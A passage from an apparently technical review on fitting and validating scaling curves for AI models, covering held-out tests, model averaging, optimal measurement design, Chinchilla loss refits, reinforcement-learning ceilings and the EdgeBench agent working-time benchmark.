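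The usual measure of error is the root mean square difference between the logarithms of predicted and observed values. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses this measure and shows held-out points in every plot of a fit. Analysts should also report the error of a trivial forecast, because a curve that doesn't clearly beat one deserves little trust. For example, Choshen and colleagues used the forecast that a large model would do no better than the best smaller one already trained, which was off by 18% on average.

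Held-out tests need precise data too. Suppose the developers in the example fit a power law to their scores at 5, 10 and 20, and hold out the score at 50. The power law predicts 24.7% and the true score is 21.7%. But chance errors in the first three scores alone give the prediction a standard error of almost 7 points, so chance could easily explain the 3-point miss. The analyst should put an interval around each prediction and be suspicious of a curve that wins on only one or two held-out points.

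### Moving the fitting window

If a formula has the right shape, refitting it without the smallest or largest inputs will make the estimated ceiling less certain but won't move it in a consistent direction. A steady drift means that the estimate is shifting to offset a mismatch between the formula's shape and the data.

The saturating exponential fitted earlier to the average score k/(k + 10) gave a false ceiling of 81% from the points at 16 and 32 tries. The points at 8 and 16 tries give 72%, those at 32 and 64 give 88%, and those at 64 and 128 give 93%. Each fit looks reasonable alone, but the ceiling rises as the fit uses later points, which shows that the formula approaches its ceiling too quickly. When Khatri and colleagues dropped the early scores from their fits, the ceiling of their power law fell, while the ceiling of their sigmoid stayed the same.

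*Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), on models that make predictions from tables of data, applies this check at seven increasing compute limits and adds a held-out measurement. The scores rise in two phases, which a single logistic curve can't fit. A power law combined with a logistic term predicts the held-out scores better, but its longer extrapolation lies above the curve fitted to all the data, so a curve that does better in the backtest can still be too optimistic further out.

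### When the curves remain tied

When several curves pass every check, the standard response is to average their forecasts using Akaike weights. Each curve's weight is proportional to e^(−Δ/2), where Δ is its AIC minus the lowest AIC. In the example, the hyperbola has a weight of 44%, the power law 39% and the general Hill curve 16%. Their weighted average forecast for an input of 1,000 is about 137%, which is impossible because a percentage score cannot exceed 100%.

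The weights reflect how well each curve fits within the measured range, so they can't show which curve is right where the forecasts diverge. Averaging is reasonable when the forecasts are close. When one forecast is several times another, it is more honest to report both, after removing any that are impossible on the scale. In the example, a forecaster could say that the score at 1,000 is likely to be between about 40% and the top of the scale, and that the power law is not useful for forecasting that score.

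When curves fit about equally well, an argument about mechanism can also decide between them. *EdgeBench* relies on one to choose among its S-shaped curves, and notes that statisticians have known since Joseph Berkson's work that the log-sigmoid and log-probit curves are hard to separate. The choice then depends entirely on that argument, which should itself be tested.

Two versions of the same formula can also fit the data almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, studied the Chinchilla-style formula for loss, which has a floor and separate power-law terms for model size and training data. On artificial data, two versions of this formula came within 1% of the best fit. At 300 times the largest training compute, their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

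One method divides the space of possible parameters into boxes and calculates the best fit that any point in each box could achieve. If that fit is worse than one already found, the method discards the whole box. It then splits the remaining boxes and repeats the process until it has bounded every forecast that a nearly optimal fit could make. Ordinary fitting programs start from a grid of guesses and return one answer, without showing which other parameters would also have fitted the data.

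On four real sets of training runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for curves that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. The most and least optimistic of these differed in the compute they required by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this spread comes from poor optimisation, since the standard fits were 2% to 180% worse than the best possible. The threshold "within 1% of the best fit" is also not a confidence level, because it doesn't account for how noisy the runs are. The recommendation to report a band of forecasts is still sound, but the band doesn't include uncertainty about the formula itself.

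### Choosing where to measure

If the developers in the example can run one more test, they should run it at the largest input they can reach. At an input of K, the true score is 0.50 of the ceiling, while the power law from the earlier comparison gives 0.62. At 3K, the true score is 0.75 of the ceiling, while the power law gives about 1.6.

When the developers refit the power law to all the scores, its exponent falls and part of that gap closes. The next table shows the deviance that remains after refitting if the scores land exactly on the hyperbola, and the approximate chance that the test on 1/A would reject the power law once the scores include binomial noise.

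| Inputs tested | Questions at each | Deviance of the power law | Chance of rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 20, 50 | 500 | 0.2 | 12% |
| 5, 10, 20, 50 | 625 | 0.3 | 13% |
| 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 | 500 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 5, 10, 20, 50, 300 | 500 | 9.6 | 93% |

The last three rows use the same total number of questions. Spreading the extra 500 over the old inputs gains almost nothing, while asking them all at 3K gives 93%, which is nearly enough to decide between the curves. To reach 93% with the original four inputs, the developers would need about 21,000 questions at each.

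If the input is effort spent on each question, such as working time, testing at a large input also takes less total effort than the 21,000-question design, which would use about nine times as much. If the input is training compute, extra questions may be cheaper, because they cost little while a larger model may cost millions of dollars. But few benchmarks have 21,000 questions, and extra questions don't remove the variation between training runs.

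Statisticians have worked out which inputs are best when the formula is known. A D-optimal design makes the joint confidence region for the parameters as small as possible. For a Michaelis–Menten curve with equal errors at every input, it puts half the measurements at the largest available input, x_max, and half at

K·x_max/(2K + x_max).

The formula follows from the slopes of the curve with respect to its two parameters. For measurements at x₁ and x₂, the precision of the joint estimate depends on the square of

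x₁·x₂·(x₂ − x₁)/((K + x₁)²·(K + x₂)²).

This expression keeps growing as the larger input, x₂, increases, so x₂ should be as large as possible, which is x_max. Setting the derivative with respect to x₁ to zero then gives the formula above. x₁ is about half of x_max when x_max is far below K, and close to K when x_max is far above K.

The next table shows the design applied to the example, with 1,000 questions at each of the two inputs and h known to be 1. As before, the margins are approximate 95% margins from standard fitting software.

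| Largest input | Second input | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 65 ± 60 |
| 100 | 33 | 65 ± 25 |
| 300 | 60 | 65 ± 8 |

The original four tests, also with 2,000 questions in total, gave 65 ± 58, so rearranging the questions below an input of 50 makes the result slightly worse. This is because binomial errors differ across inputs. Extending the tests to an input of 3K cuts the margin to about a seventh.

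A design with two inputs can't show whether the hyperbola was the right formula, because any two-parameter curve can pass through two points.

In 1975 Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov proposed designs meant for telling formulas apart, now called T-optimal. The analyst assumes that one curve is true, lets the rival adjust its parameters to fit as well as it can, and chooses the inputs that leave the largest remaining misfit:

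T = min over the rival's parameters of Σ wᵢ·(true(xᵢ) − rival(xᵢ))²,

where wᵢ is the share of measurements at input xᵢ. The deviances in the table of extra tests are this sum with each difference in standard errors, multiplied by the number of tests. Against a two-parameter rival, the design needs at least three inputs.

*Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) describes comparing the Michaelis–Menten curve with a modified version of itself as a standard example for such designs. A related approach, Ds-optimal design, focuses on estimating the parameters that distinguish the larger formula from the smaller one. The Hill curve and the power law differ by one such parameter, 1/A. *Optimal discrimination designs* (2009) explains how the two approaches are related and shows that they lead to the same design in some cases where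 one of the competing formulas is linear.

All these designs depend on a guess at the curve's parameters. *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) compares the Michaelis–Menten curve with a version that has an added baseline, over inputs from 1 to 2. The best design uses both ends of the range and one point between them, but the position of that point and the number of measurements at each input depend on the assumed parameters. A poor guess makes the design less efficient, so the paper develops designs that perform tolerably over a range of guesses. AI developers could also work in stages, estimating K from the first few scores and using that estimate to choose the next input.

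### How researchers fit curves in practice

The evidence on which curve fits best is older and broader for learning curves, which plot a model's performance against the number of training examples. *The Shape of Learning Curves* lists 14 formulas that researchers have tried. Several studies favour a power law with a constant added, including one of machine translation in 30 settings. A study of a decision-tree method on 121 data sets instead favoured an exponential with a constant. One of its formulas fitted well in 86 cases, and the exponential had the lowest error in 64, compared with 13 for the power law with a constant.

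That study scored the curves only on the points used to fit them, so its results are weak evidence of how well they extrapolate. Most papers on neural networks fit a power law without trying any other curve. The review concludes that the power law is only "a good candidate", and recommends splitting the points on each curve into a fitting set and a test set.

Some curves don't fit any smooth formula of this kind. In *LCDB 1.0*, Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2022) collected learning curves for 20 classification methods on 246 data sets, and concluded that most curves improve steadily with diminishing returns. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) found that only 196 of those data sets were usable because results were missing. They expanded the database to 265 data sets and measured each curve at four times as many training sizes. About 14% of the curves were "ill-behaved", meaning that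 performance got significantly worse with more data at some point, or that returns increased where they should have diminished. The same tests flagged 8% of the curves in the old database.

Up to 5% of curves could fail these tests by chance, and the earlier figure was barely higher than that. The problem affected 1.5% of curves for decision trees, 28% for small neural networks and 58% for one type of support vector machine, an older classification method. When Yan and colleagues fitted a four-parameter power law, the typical squared error was more than ten times larger on curves that got worse at some point than on curves that didn't. These are small models trained on tabular data, so the percentages don't carry over to large language models, but they are a reason to plot the scores before choosing a formula.

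Li and colleagues surveyed how 51 papers report AI scaling laws. Of these, 45 gave a fitted law, but only 28 described how they had fitted it and 19 provided analysis code. The papers that reported their number of data points used between 4 and several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. Only 13 papers trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues write that a majority did not validate their law in any meaningful way, though the survey's table shows that the majority is narrow.

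They also refitted three sets of training runs, changing one decision at a time. The starting guesses, the choice of checkpoints and the range of model sizes all affected the result. When they removed their largest models, leaving only those up to about 100 million parameters, the predicted best ratio of training data to model size changed greatly.

Choshen and colleagues used one procedure to fit over 1,000 scaling laws to losses from 485 language models in more than 40 families, then compared each prediction with the loss of the largest model in the family. The best laws typically had an error of about 4%, similar to the variation between repeated training runs. That is accurate enough for many choices between training methods, but forecasts of compute are less accurate, because on a pure power law with an exponent of 0.050, a 4% error in loss corresponds to a factor of 2.2 in compute.

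Fits that used checkpoints from throughout training, except the earliest ones, predicted the final loss much better than fits that used only checkpoints from the end. For some families, excluding checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens of training cut the error from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%. So an analyst can use checkpoints to estimate a curve even though they are far from independent, as long as the interval comes from resampling whole runs.

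Choshen and colleagues also found that three combinations of the formula's five parameters accounted for 99.5% of the differences in fitted parameters between families. The size of each power-law term rose and fell with its exponent, much as the ceiling and half-saturation point do on the ridge. Choshen and colleagues suggest that simpler formulas might work equally well.

Choshen and colleagues found that larger models were generally more useful for predicting the target model, but one unlucky training run could spoil a fit. In the Pythia family, adding the 2.8-billion-parameter model sometimes made predictions worse, and cross-validation on the smaller models did not identify it as the cause. They recommend training at least five models of different sizes, even if some have to be small, which partly qualifies the case for a single large measurement. The binomial calculation for the test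 at 3K assumed no variation between runs, so a developer who can train two models near the top of the range should do so before trusting the bend.

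## Fits to training compute

Researchers fitted the first scaling curves for language models to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They measured loss, which falls smoothly and has no 100% limit, so a pure power law can fit it over a long range. For benchmark scores and reinforcement learning, researchers have mostly used formulas with a ceiling.

### The floor under the loss

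Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted a pure power law in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They estimated the lowest loss achievable with C FLOP of training compute as about (2.7 × 10²⁸/C)^0.050. In this formula, loss approaches zero as compute grows, although they noted that loss must level off before reaching zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the study behind the Chinchilla model, added a floor of 1.69:

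loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6·N·D FLOP. If developers choose the best N and D for each compute budget, the reducible part of the loss (the part above 1.69) shrinks as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.34 × 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15. This is three times the exponent of Kaplan and colleagues, but the 0.15 exponent applies only to the reducible part of the loss.

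In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data points from the Chinchilla study's published plots and refitted the same formula. They found a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data. They calculated that confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs, whereas the Chinchilla team probably made fewer than 500.

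The next table compares the loss under the three fits, with the best choice of N and D at each budget.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan and colleagues | Chinchilla as published | Chinchilla refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.96 | 2.99 | 2.93 |
| 10²¹ | 2.35 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.66 | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| 10²⁷ | 1.18 | 1.77 | 1.86 |

Between 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP, the three curves stay within 0.1 of each other. The two studies used different text and tokenized it differently, so the close match is partly luck. At 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times the compute of GPT-4, the pure power law is far below the other two.

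The curves differ even more in how much compute they predict a given loss will take. To reach a loss of 1.9, a developer would need about 7 × 10²² FLOP on the pure power law, 1.4 × 10²⁴ on the published Chinchilla fit and 2.1 × 10²⁵ on the refitted one. The last two estimates differ by a factor of 15, even though both come from fitting the same formula to the same training runs. A loss of 1.75 takes about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP on the published fit and is impossible on the refitted one.

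These formulas also lack a plateau for small amounts of training data. *Practical Scaling Laws*, from May 2026, objects that the Chinchilla formula sends the loss to infinity as the training data shrink, although a model that has learned nothing has a finite loss. Such a model gives every token the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens its loss is ln 32,000, or about 10.4. With the published Chinchilla constants, the formula exceeds that value for any model trained on fewer than about a million tokens. Nobody trains a large language model on so little text, but scientific models are often trained on small data sets because each example is expensive.

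The proposed replacement has a limit at both ends:

loss = E + (L₀ − E)·u/(1 + u), with u = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ.

E is the floor, L₀ is the loss of the uninformed model, T is the number of training examples including repeats, and D is the number of distinct examples. The third term of u grows when a model is large relative to its data and starts to memorise it. If the first term is much larger than the others, the loss follows a Hill curve in N, with a half-saturation point at a^(1/α). When u is small, the formula is close to Chinchilla's.

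This formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests on held-out runs with more compute or more data. The upper plateau explains only part of that success. In the tests on higher compute, the Chinchilla formula was off by about 2% on Chinchilla's own runs and by nearly 40% on small networks that read handwritten digits. An older formula with both limits, but without the term for memorising, was off by about 34% on the digits and did worse than Chinchilla's on the language models.

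### Accuracy as a function of compute

A benchmark score has a lower limit, set by guessing, as well as an upper one. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy directly to training compute on twelve benchmarks. They trained language models with up to 17 billion parameters, using 20 tokens of text per parameter for the main fits. They rejected a plain power law because some scores, including those on a test of everyday reasoning called HellaSwag, sped up at low compute before slowing down. Instead they used

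−ln(accuracy) = a/C^α.

Krajewski and colleagues call their fit a power law in training compute, C, which is correct for the negative logarithm of accuracy, a/C^α. Accuracy itself is e^(−a/C^α), a log-Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 100%. Brown and colleagues fitted the same type of curve to repeated attempts. For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored zero.

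They fitted the formula to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a broken power law with one break. Each formula had the smaller error on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the evidence for preferring one is slight. Both formulas had their largest errors on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, at 5.6 and 8.1 points.

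Many earlier forecasts used two stages, predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. In a separate comparison, two versions of that method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to first-stage errors that the second stage amplifies.

The main formula assumes that accuracy approaches 100% as compute grows, so the results don't establish that it will. Krajewski and colleagues reason that a model with unlimited compute could answer every question correctly, but they also offer a version of the formula with a lower maximum for benchmarks with faulty questions.

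A test that extrapolates to only 6.7 times the compute can hardly distinguish the paper's formula from a Hill curve with a lower ceiling. Suppose accuracy is 30% at 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP and 50% at 6 × 10²¹. At 6.7 times the larger budget, the paper's formula gives 64%, while a Hill curve through the same two points with a ceiling of 70% gives 61%. At 100 times the larger budget, they give 79% and 68%.

The curves also depend on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on general web text, accuracy on eight benchmarks still rose predictably, but performance on code and mathematics stayed at chance level. More compute doesn't help much if the data lack relevant material, so "unlimited compute" has to include suitable data.

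On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they extended the formula to repeated attempts. The exponent on the number of attempts increased with training compute, so each doubling of attempts closed more of the gap to full coverage for better-trained models. By contrast, Brown and colleagues had found that curves within a model family were similarly steep but shifted sideways. If the spread of difficulty explains the exponent, more training must also have reduced the number of problems that a model almost never solves.

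### The best scores at a given compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how high scores reach at a given pretraining compute across many developers' models, rather than in a controlled set of training runs using one method. They combined about 5,000 existing evaluations with more than 2,000 of their own, on six benchmarks. For each benchmark they fitted a curve meant to lie above 98% of the models' scores at every level of compute. The fit penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it.

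The main curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of compute, which makes it a Hill curve in compute itself. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it gives scores of 83% on IFEval, which tests instruction following; 56% on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge; and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. The compute figure includes only pretraining, although the scores come from models that developers have trained further in various ways.

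Zhang and colleagues sorted models by date into four periods, fitted a curve to each of the first three, and tested each curve on the next period. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That is fairly stable, but a result within this margin could still have 4% of newer models above the curve, twice the intended 2%.

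More of the newer models exceeded the earliest curve in mathematics, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, than on the other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues later evaluated 2,400 models missing from the original leaderboard, some released as late as March 2026. The old curves still lay above the best scores on most benchmarks, but in mathematics the newer models had raised the limit, mainly at high compute.

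A separate fit included model size and release date. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated upper limit on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the earliest date in the data to 94% at the latest. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. A ceiling fitted to one year's mathematics scores is therefore a poor guide to the next year's ceiling, because developers find better ways to train models of the same size.

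The tests only weakly support the logistic shape. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a constant, a step function and a more flexible rising curve, but not with a power law or a log-linear curve. On the later models, the step function did nearly as well as the logistic, with an average penalty of 0.00500 compared with 0.00493, and the flexible curve had a penalty of 0.00492. The tests also used only levels of compute that both periods covered, so they measured whether a curve stays valid over time, not whether it extrapolates to larger budgets.

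### Predicting a 100,000 GPU-hour run

Khatri and colleagues had much more control over reinforcement learning. They trained many variations of one method and fitted the Hill curve to scores on 1,000 mathematics problems held back from training. Every 100 training steps, the model answered each problem 16 times, and the score was the share of correct answers.

Estimating the ceiling, half-saturation point and steepness all at once proved difficult, so the fit used a grid of ceilings from 45% to 80%, in half-point steps, and 100 half-saturation points from 100 to 40,000 GPU-hours. For each pair, a program found the best steepness. The final fit was the combination with the smallest sum of squared errors.

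The curve for the longest run was fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours before training continued to 100,000, and the later scores followed the prediction closely. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 64.5%, a half-saturation point of about 10,900 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.7.

The next table shows how much was left to predict. It gives the share of the total gain that each run had made when the fit stopped and when the prediction ended, calculated from the published parameters. Scout is a larger model from Meta.

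| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Predicted up to (GPU-hours) | Share of gain at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, large batch | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% and 98% |
| 8 billion parameters, standard batch | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% and 97% |
| Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% and 98% |

In the longest run, a forecast of no further gain after 50,000 GPU-hours would have been at most about three points too low. The actual prediction was correct, and it is useful to know that training stayed stable for so long. But all three predictions started after the model had made about nine-tenths of its gain, so they don't show that the same method could find the ceiling from scores around the half-saturation point, where a prediction would save the most compute.

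### Why the rival curve missed the ceiling

When the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours instead of 1,500, the power law's estimate of this run's ceiling fell from 100% to 74%, while the sigmoid's stayed at 64.5%, close to the observed level. Both formulas assume a ceiling, so this result concerns only how the score approaches it. The evidence that this run saturates is that its score nearly stopped rising.

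According to the fitted Hill curve, the model had made only 3% of its gain at 1,500 GPU-hours and 21% at 5,000. On a logarithmic compute axis, a Hill curve gets steeper up to the half-saturation point, whereas a power law with a ceiling gets flatter throughout. The power law therefore can't closely match both the early and later scores, and in this case including the early ones made the estimated ceiling too high. Khatri and colleagues report that the power law gave the correct ceiling when they fitted it only to high-compute scores, for example from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. In that range the model had made 85% to 95% of its gain, and the two formulas give nearly the same curve.

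Very few scores caused the shift from 100% to 74%. The run took about 7,400 steps, with a test every 100. If the steps took roughly equal time, only two or three of the roughly 37 tests in the first half of the run fell between 1,500 and 5,000 GPU-hours. The estimate of 100% is also the highest possible pass rate, so the fit may have stopped at that limit.

Khatri and colleagues normally leave out scores before 1,500 GPU-hours, which could have favoured the sigmoid. In this run, leaving them out made little difference. Including them left the estimated ceiling at 64.5%, and fitting all the scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours gave 65.5%. The sigmoid is clearly the better of the two formulas for this run, though other S-shaped curves might fit it just as well.

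To measure chance variation, they repeated a smaller version of the run three times. The estimated ceilings varied by up to 1.5 points either way, and they adopted a two-point margin. Three runs give only a rough estimate of that variation.

The method also works only while training stays stable. One older recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because more and more of the model's answers were cut off at the length limit. At the standard batch size, cutting off 10% to 15% of answers typically made performance fall, and performance didn't recover without intervention. A saturating curve can't predict a fall, so Khatri and colleagues recommend watching the share of cut-off answers as a warning sign.

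### What moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then changed one feature at a time in longer runs. Batch size is the number of answers the model learns from in each step.

| Version of ScaleRL | Half-saturation point (GPU-hours) | Steepness | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, batch of 768 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Batch of 512 | 2,818 | 1.77 | 60.5% |
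| Batch of 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Longer answers | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| 8 answers per problem | 2,542 | 2.44 | 58.5% |
| 32 answers per problem | 2,936 | 2.07 | 59.5% |
| Scout, the larger model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

The larger model had by far the highest ceiling, and it passed the smaller model's best score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Longer answers and larger batches raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, more than the two-point margin, but quadrupled the half-saturation point. On the fitted curves, the batch of 2,048 overtakes the batch of 768 only after 30,000 to 57,000 GPU-hours, for any starting score between 0 and 40%, so a developer with 16,000 GPU-hours would do better with the smaller batch.

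Khatri and colleagues report that changing the number of answers per problem, with the total batch size held constant, made little difference. Their estimated ceilings range from 58.5% to 61%, a spread slightly wider than their margin of error, so a small effect is possible.

In earlier and shorter experiments, the training objective and numerical precision affected the ceiling most. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. Computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers reduced this mismatch and raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Two newer objectives, CISPO and GSPO, also had much higher ceilings than the older DAPO. With DAPO, even the setting that limits the size of each update changed the ceiling.

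Khatri and colleagues conclude that most other choices mainly affect efficiency, including how training averages over answers, how it rescales rewards, and whether it stops using problems that have become easy. But dropping easy problems raised the ceiling in one of their experiments. They also classify the scheme for generating answers while the model is being updated as an efficiency choice in their summary, but as one of the few choices that move the ceiling in an appendix. In the main experiment, the faster scheme had a similar or slightly higher ceiling and reached it with much less compute.

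The effects of separate changes aren't additive either. When the team removed one feature at a time from the full ScaleRL recipe, every version had a ceiling within the two-point margin, including the one without the 32-bit fix. Several features apparently protect against the same failures, so removing one has little effect when the others are present. The 32-bit fix mattered again when the team trained Scout.

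The ceilings from the early experiments are less certain than the later ones. Many of those runs lasted only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. If they had ScaleRL's half-saturation point and steepness, their scores between 1,500 and 4,000 GPU-hours would rise from about 27% to 70% of the gain, and a Hill curve is almost indistinguishable from a log-linear one in that range. The early recipes may have had different parameters, but the two-point margin came from runs four times as long, so it is probably too small for the early runs. The 9-point jump from better precision is large enough to take seriously, but an estimated difference of two or three points is not.

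Finally, a ceiling on the held-out problems applies to problems like those in training, and not necessarily to others. In runs with small batches, scores on other benchmarks stopped improving while the held-out score was still rising. This did not happen with larger batches.

### Shorter runs on several benchmarks

Cheng and colleagues also tested predictions on other benchmarks. Both runs started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters. The mathematics run used 48,000 problems, and the mixed run added 5,000 programming problems. They fitted each curve to the first 200 steps twice, once against GPU-hours and once against training steps.

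In the next table, LiveCodeBench tests programming and ACPBench tests planning. The columns give the ceiling and half-saturation point of the log-sigmoid (Hill) curve.

| Training data | Benchmark | Ceiling, GPU-hour fit | K in GPU-hours | Ceiling, step fit | K in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH-500 | 100% | 4,170 | 100% | 207 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 36.1% | 810 | 37.9% | 77 |
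| Mathematics | AIME 2025 | 26.2% | 910 | 25.9% | 72 |
| Mathematics | LiveCodeBench | 100% | over 1,000,000 | 100% | over 10,000 |
| Mathematics | ACPBench | 69.3% | 1,580 | 72.3% | 137 |
| Mixed | MATH-500 | 90.4% | 590 | 90.9% | 48 |
| Mixed | AIME 2024 | 46.6% | 830 | 45.8% | 55 |
| Mixed | AIME 2025 | 35.8% | 1,120 | 36.2% | 74 |
| Mixed | LiveCodeBench | 48.5% | 8,930 | 38.0% | 57 |
| Mixed | ACPBench | 76.2% | 1,170 | 74.0% | 60 |

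Some of these ceilings are clearly not estimates of a real limit. For the mathematics run, the ceilings on MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench are 100%, the highest value the fit allowed. On LiveCodeBench, the half-saturation point is also far outside the measured range, so those scores contain almost no information about either parameter. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, fitting the same scores against steps instead of GPU-hours lowers the ceiling from 48.5% to 38.0%. On AIME 2024, the mixed run's step-based ceiling is 45.8%, slightly below the 46.2% the model had already scored at step 200.

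The log-linear curve fitted about as well as the log-sigmoid. With compute measured in GPU-hours, R² for the individual benchmarks ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 for the log-sigmoid and from 0.85 to 0.98 for the log-linear curve. The log-linear curve had the higher R² in three of the ten cases, despite having one fewer parameter.

In the extension to step 350, the log-linear curve predicted the mathematics run better and the log-sigmoid predicted the mixed run better, but the mixed run was more informative. With the step-based parameters, the log-sigmoid predicts an AIME 2024 score of 36.0% for the mathematics run at step 350, and the log-linear curve predicts 38.2%. That gap is less than one problem on a 30-problem test. For the mixed run, the predictions are much further apart, at 45.5% and 54.9%. The log-sigmoid predicted that run better on MATH-500, AIME and ACPBench, and on the average of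 all five benchmarks. The results therefore favour saturation more than an even split between the two runs would suggest, although the clearer evidence comes from a single training run.

Predictions for programming and planning were less reliable than those for mathematics. The average over the five benchmarks was smoother than the individual scores, so a good fit to the average doesn't mean each benchmark is predictable.

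Other teams also disagree about the shape of the curve. Besides Meta's report on Muse Spark, Cheng and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Tan and colleagues and Shen and colleagues, that use a log-linear curve for reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues tested their predictions on problems like those in training, as Khatri and colleagues did. None of this contradicts the 100,000 GPU-hour run, because most developers stop training well before the curve flattens.

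Cheng and colleagues also derive both curves from a theory of reinforcement learning. In their model, an AI system first chooses a reasoning strategy and then carries it out, and training makes the strategies that lead to correct answers more likely. As the probability of choosing a valid strategy rises from a to b, both curves approximate the score with an error that shrinks as (b − a)². The main text gives an error bound below 1% for rises of up to 30 percentage points, but an example in the appendix has bounds of 4.9% for the log-sigmoid curve and 1.75% for the log-linear curve.

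The theory explains why either curve can fit a short stretch of training. It gives no reason to trust the fitted ceiling, because the curve that best fits that stretch can level off at a different score from the one the system would eventually reach.

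## Fits to effort after training

Giving a finished model more time costs far less than training a new one, so researchers can measure how performance changes with effort on many tasks and repeat each run. *EdgeBench*, which ByteDance's Seed team published in July 2026, draws on about 38,000 hours of work by AI agents, which are models that run programs, edit files and act on the results without a person directing each step.

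### Twelve hours on one task

The benchmark has 134 tasks: 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in optimisation, 19 in professional work such as finance and law, 13 in formal mathematics and 8 in games. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on each. An agent works in its own workspace, where it can run tests, and submits versions to a separate grader that returns scores or error reports. The grader also scores the unfinished work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the result.

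Five models attempted every task three times, for 12 hours each time. The ByteDance team took the best score each run had achieved so far and averaged it over runs and tasks. They then fitted

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β),

where t is working time. This is the Hill curve with a starting score of zero. S_max is the ceiling, t_mid the half-saturation point and β the steepness. R² was at least 0.997 for every model.

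| Hours worked | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 29.7 | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 44.5 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 29.0 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 46.3 | 38.0 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 47.6 | 38.9 | 36.5 | 30.9 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 37.4 | 31.0 |

The team also fitted the Hill curve to the first 6.5 hours alone and used it to predict the rest, which slightly less than doubled the working time. The typical error was below one point for every model, though scores rose by only about two to four points in those last hours. For Opus 4.8, predicting no further gain would have given a final score about 3 points too low, and a log-linear curve fitted to its scores at 2, 4 and 6 hours ends 3 points too high. The Hill curve did better than both.

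The team also reports an R² of at least 0.997 for these forecasts, probably calculated over the whole run. An R² that high over the last 5.5 hours alone would require errors of about a tenth of a point or less, but GPT-5.4's scores drifted away from its forecast. Interruptions to OpenAI's service, which became frequent in the second half of the GPT-5.4 runs, may partly explain the drift.

In longer runs, four models worked for 28 hours on 80 of the tasks, and two worked for 72 hours on 18 of them. The Hill curve fitted the averages from these runs with an R² of at least 0.993. These are fits to completed runs, and predicting hours 12 to 72 from the first 12 would be a much harder test.

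### Several curves, one set of scores

*EdgeBench* compares the Hill curve with three other S-curves and a log-linear curve, pooling the errors from the 12-, 28- and 72-hour runs. Neither that comparison nor the appendix on curve shapes includes a power law, with or without a ceiling, but the six published scores for Opus 4.8 are enough for a rough check of both forms. The next table shows the paper's pooled errors beside the results of least-squares fits of each curve to those six scores. Errors are root mean square, in points.

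| Curve | Pooled error in *EdgeBench* | Error on six Opus 4.8 scores | Ceiling | Forecast for 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill (log-sigmoid) | 0.390 | 0.12 | 55 | 54 |
| Log-probit | 0.398 | 0.13 | 54 | 54 |
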